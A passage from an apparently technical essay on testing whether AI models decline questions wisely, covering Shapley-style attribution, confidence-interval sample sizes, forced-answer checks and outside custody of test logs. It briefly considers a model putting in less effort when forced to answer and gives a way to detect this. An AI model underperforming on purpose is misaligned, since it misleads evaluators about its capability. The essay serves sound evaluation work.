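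The last row applies when a developer has already reported that a model declines to answer more often and the tester can't reproduce the increase. The tester's runs alone can't show which of the three causes is responsible, so the tester would need the developer's logs and settings.

### Dividing a gain

Real results will often match several rows at once. In the mixture described earlier, for example, the new model gets ten of its 40 declined questions right when forced to answer (a capability of 55, a d′ of 1.34 and a criterion of −0.24). Suppose the old model's confidence was uninformative. With a one-point penalty for errors, the score rises from −10 to 30.

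To divide the 40 points, the tester calculates what a model would score with some of the old components and some of the new ones. (The counts are rounded.)

| Capability | Monitoring | Caution | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 45 | 55 | −10 |
| New | Old | Old | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Old | New | Old | 45 | 55 | −10 |
| Old | Old | New | 27 | 33 | −6 |
| New | New | Old | 55 | 45 | 10 |
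| New | Old | New | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| Old | New | New | 37 | 18 | 19 |
| New | New | New | 45 | 15 | 30 |

How much each component adds depends on the order in which the tester swaps them. Monitoring adds nothing if it is swapped first, because a model that answers everything doesn't use its confidence. If it is swapped last, it raises the score by 24 points, from 6 to 30. Caution adds 29 points once the new monitoring is in place, but lowers the score by 4 if it is swapped after capability and before monitoring, since the model then withholds answers at random when most of them are right. Capability adds between 11 and 20 points.

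A common solution is to average each factor's contribution over all six possible orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. That assigns about 16 points to capability and 12 each to monitoring and caution. The average is a convention, and the ranges are more informative because they show that monitoring and caution each added little without the other. The division also depends on the penalty. With no penalty, both models score 45, because the new model lost ten right answers through caution, as many as it had gained through capability.

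Some rows of the table can come from real data. Forcing the new model to answer everything gives the fifth row, and withholding the old model's least confident answers gives the fourth. The row with new capability and old monitoring is more doubtful, because such a model may not be possible. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) identifies several components of the shortfall in a system that can decline to answer, including errors in its answers and errors in ranking them by confidence. It points out that a model with better estimates of the right answer will also tend to rank its answers better. The calculation may therefore credit monitoring with some of the effect of better problem-solving.

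### How many questions

Suppose the tester forces answers to n questions that the model declined, and none is right. The true success rate on such questions could still be as high as

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

at the upper end of a 95% interval.

| Forced answers, none right | Highest true success rate in the interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 40 | 9% |
| 72 | 5% |
| 367 | 1% |

OpenAI's olympiad model left one question blank, and Siege left five blank in First Proof's October round. A wrong forced answer to the olympiad problem would have revealed almost nothing about the model's chances on similar problems. Even after five wrong answers, Siege could still have been able to solve half the problems it declines. If ten of 40 forced answers are right, the confidence interval for the model's success rate on declined problems runs from 13% to 41%. The whole interval is below 50%, so with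 a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the model was right, on the whole, to decline.

Comparing how well two models monitor themselves takes more questions. Suppose the old model's AUROC is 0.70 and the new one's is 0.80, and each gets half the questions right when forced to answer. By a standard approximation, a test needs about 370 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, and about 620 at the stricter 0.005. If the models get 90% right, it needs about 1,230 at the stricter threshold, because errors are scarcer. These figures assume the two sets of results are independent. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number needed.

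Repeated attempts at the same problems do not replace new problems. Four attempts at each of ten problems show how consistently the model performs on those ten, but they give much less information about its performance on other problems than one attempt at each of 40 would.

The test is practical for short factual questions. Each question takes 16 sessions per model, four for forced attempts and 12 for free attempts (four at each of three penalties). For 620 questions and two models, that comes to 19,840 sessions, each with a reply of a few words.

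### Objections to forced answers and outside runs

A model forced to answer a question it would otherwise decline might write down anything. The tester would then underestimate its capability and mistake better solving for better monitoring. To check for this, the tester can take the questions the model chose to answer in the free sessions and compare its scores on them in both kinds of session. If it got 45 of those 60 right when free and only 33 when forced, the forced sessions are reducing its effort. Even if the scores match, the model could be putting less effort into only the questions it would decline, so the tester can also compare how long it works on those in each kind of session. With a reasoning model, the log of a free session may also contain a tentative answer from before the model declined, which graders can mark too.

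Refereeing wrong proofs takes a lot of expert time. First Proof's June round needed about thirty specialists for 39 proofs. At that rate, one proof per model for each of 620 problems would need about 950 specialists. Mathematicians can instead read a random sample of the forced proofs to estimate how many are right. If none of 72 sampled proofs is right, the success rate on declined problems is probably below 5%. Referees can also stop at the first fatal error, and a computer can check the proof if the problem can be stated in Lean. The full comparison of monitoring is more practical with problems that have a short final answer, although a model may judge those answers better or worse than it judges its proofs.

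Some harnesses have no forced mode. If such a harness rejects every attempt, the tester can save the one the harness ranked highest. If the harness doesn't rank attempts, the tester can pick one at random and report that the choice was random. If a run times out, the tester can use the latest draft as the answer. Some runs will leave no draft, and the tester then has to report capability as a range.

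Companies may refuse to let outsiders run their models, but they cannot easily stop tests of a model they sell to the public. A tester can carry out most of the steps on such a model without permission, though without seeing what happens inside the company's harness. For an unreleased model, the company could run the test itself, with an outside observer who supplies the questions and receives the complete log before anyone releases the correct answers. This is weaker than outside custody, because the company could rehearse on similar questions or substitute another model. It would still prevent the company from removing wrong answers after grading, since the observer would already have them.
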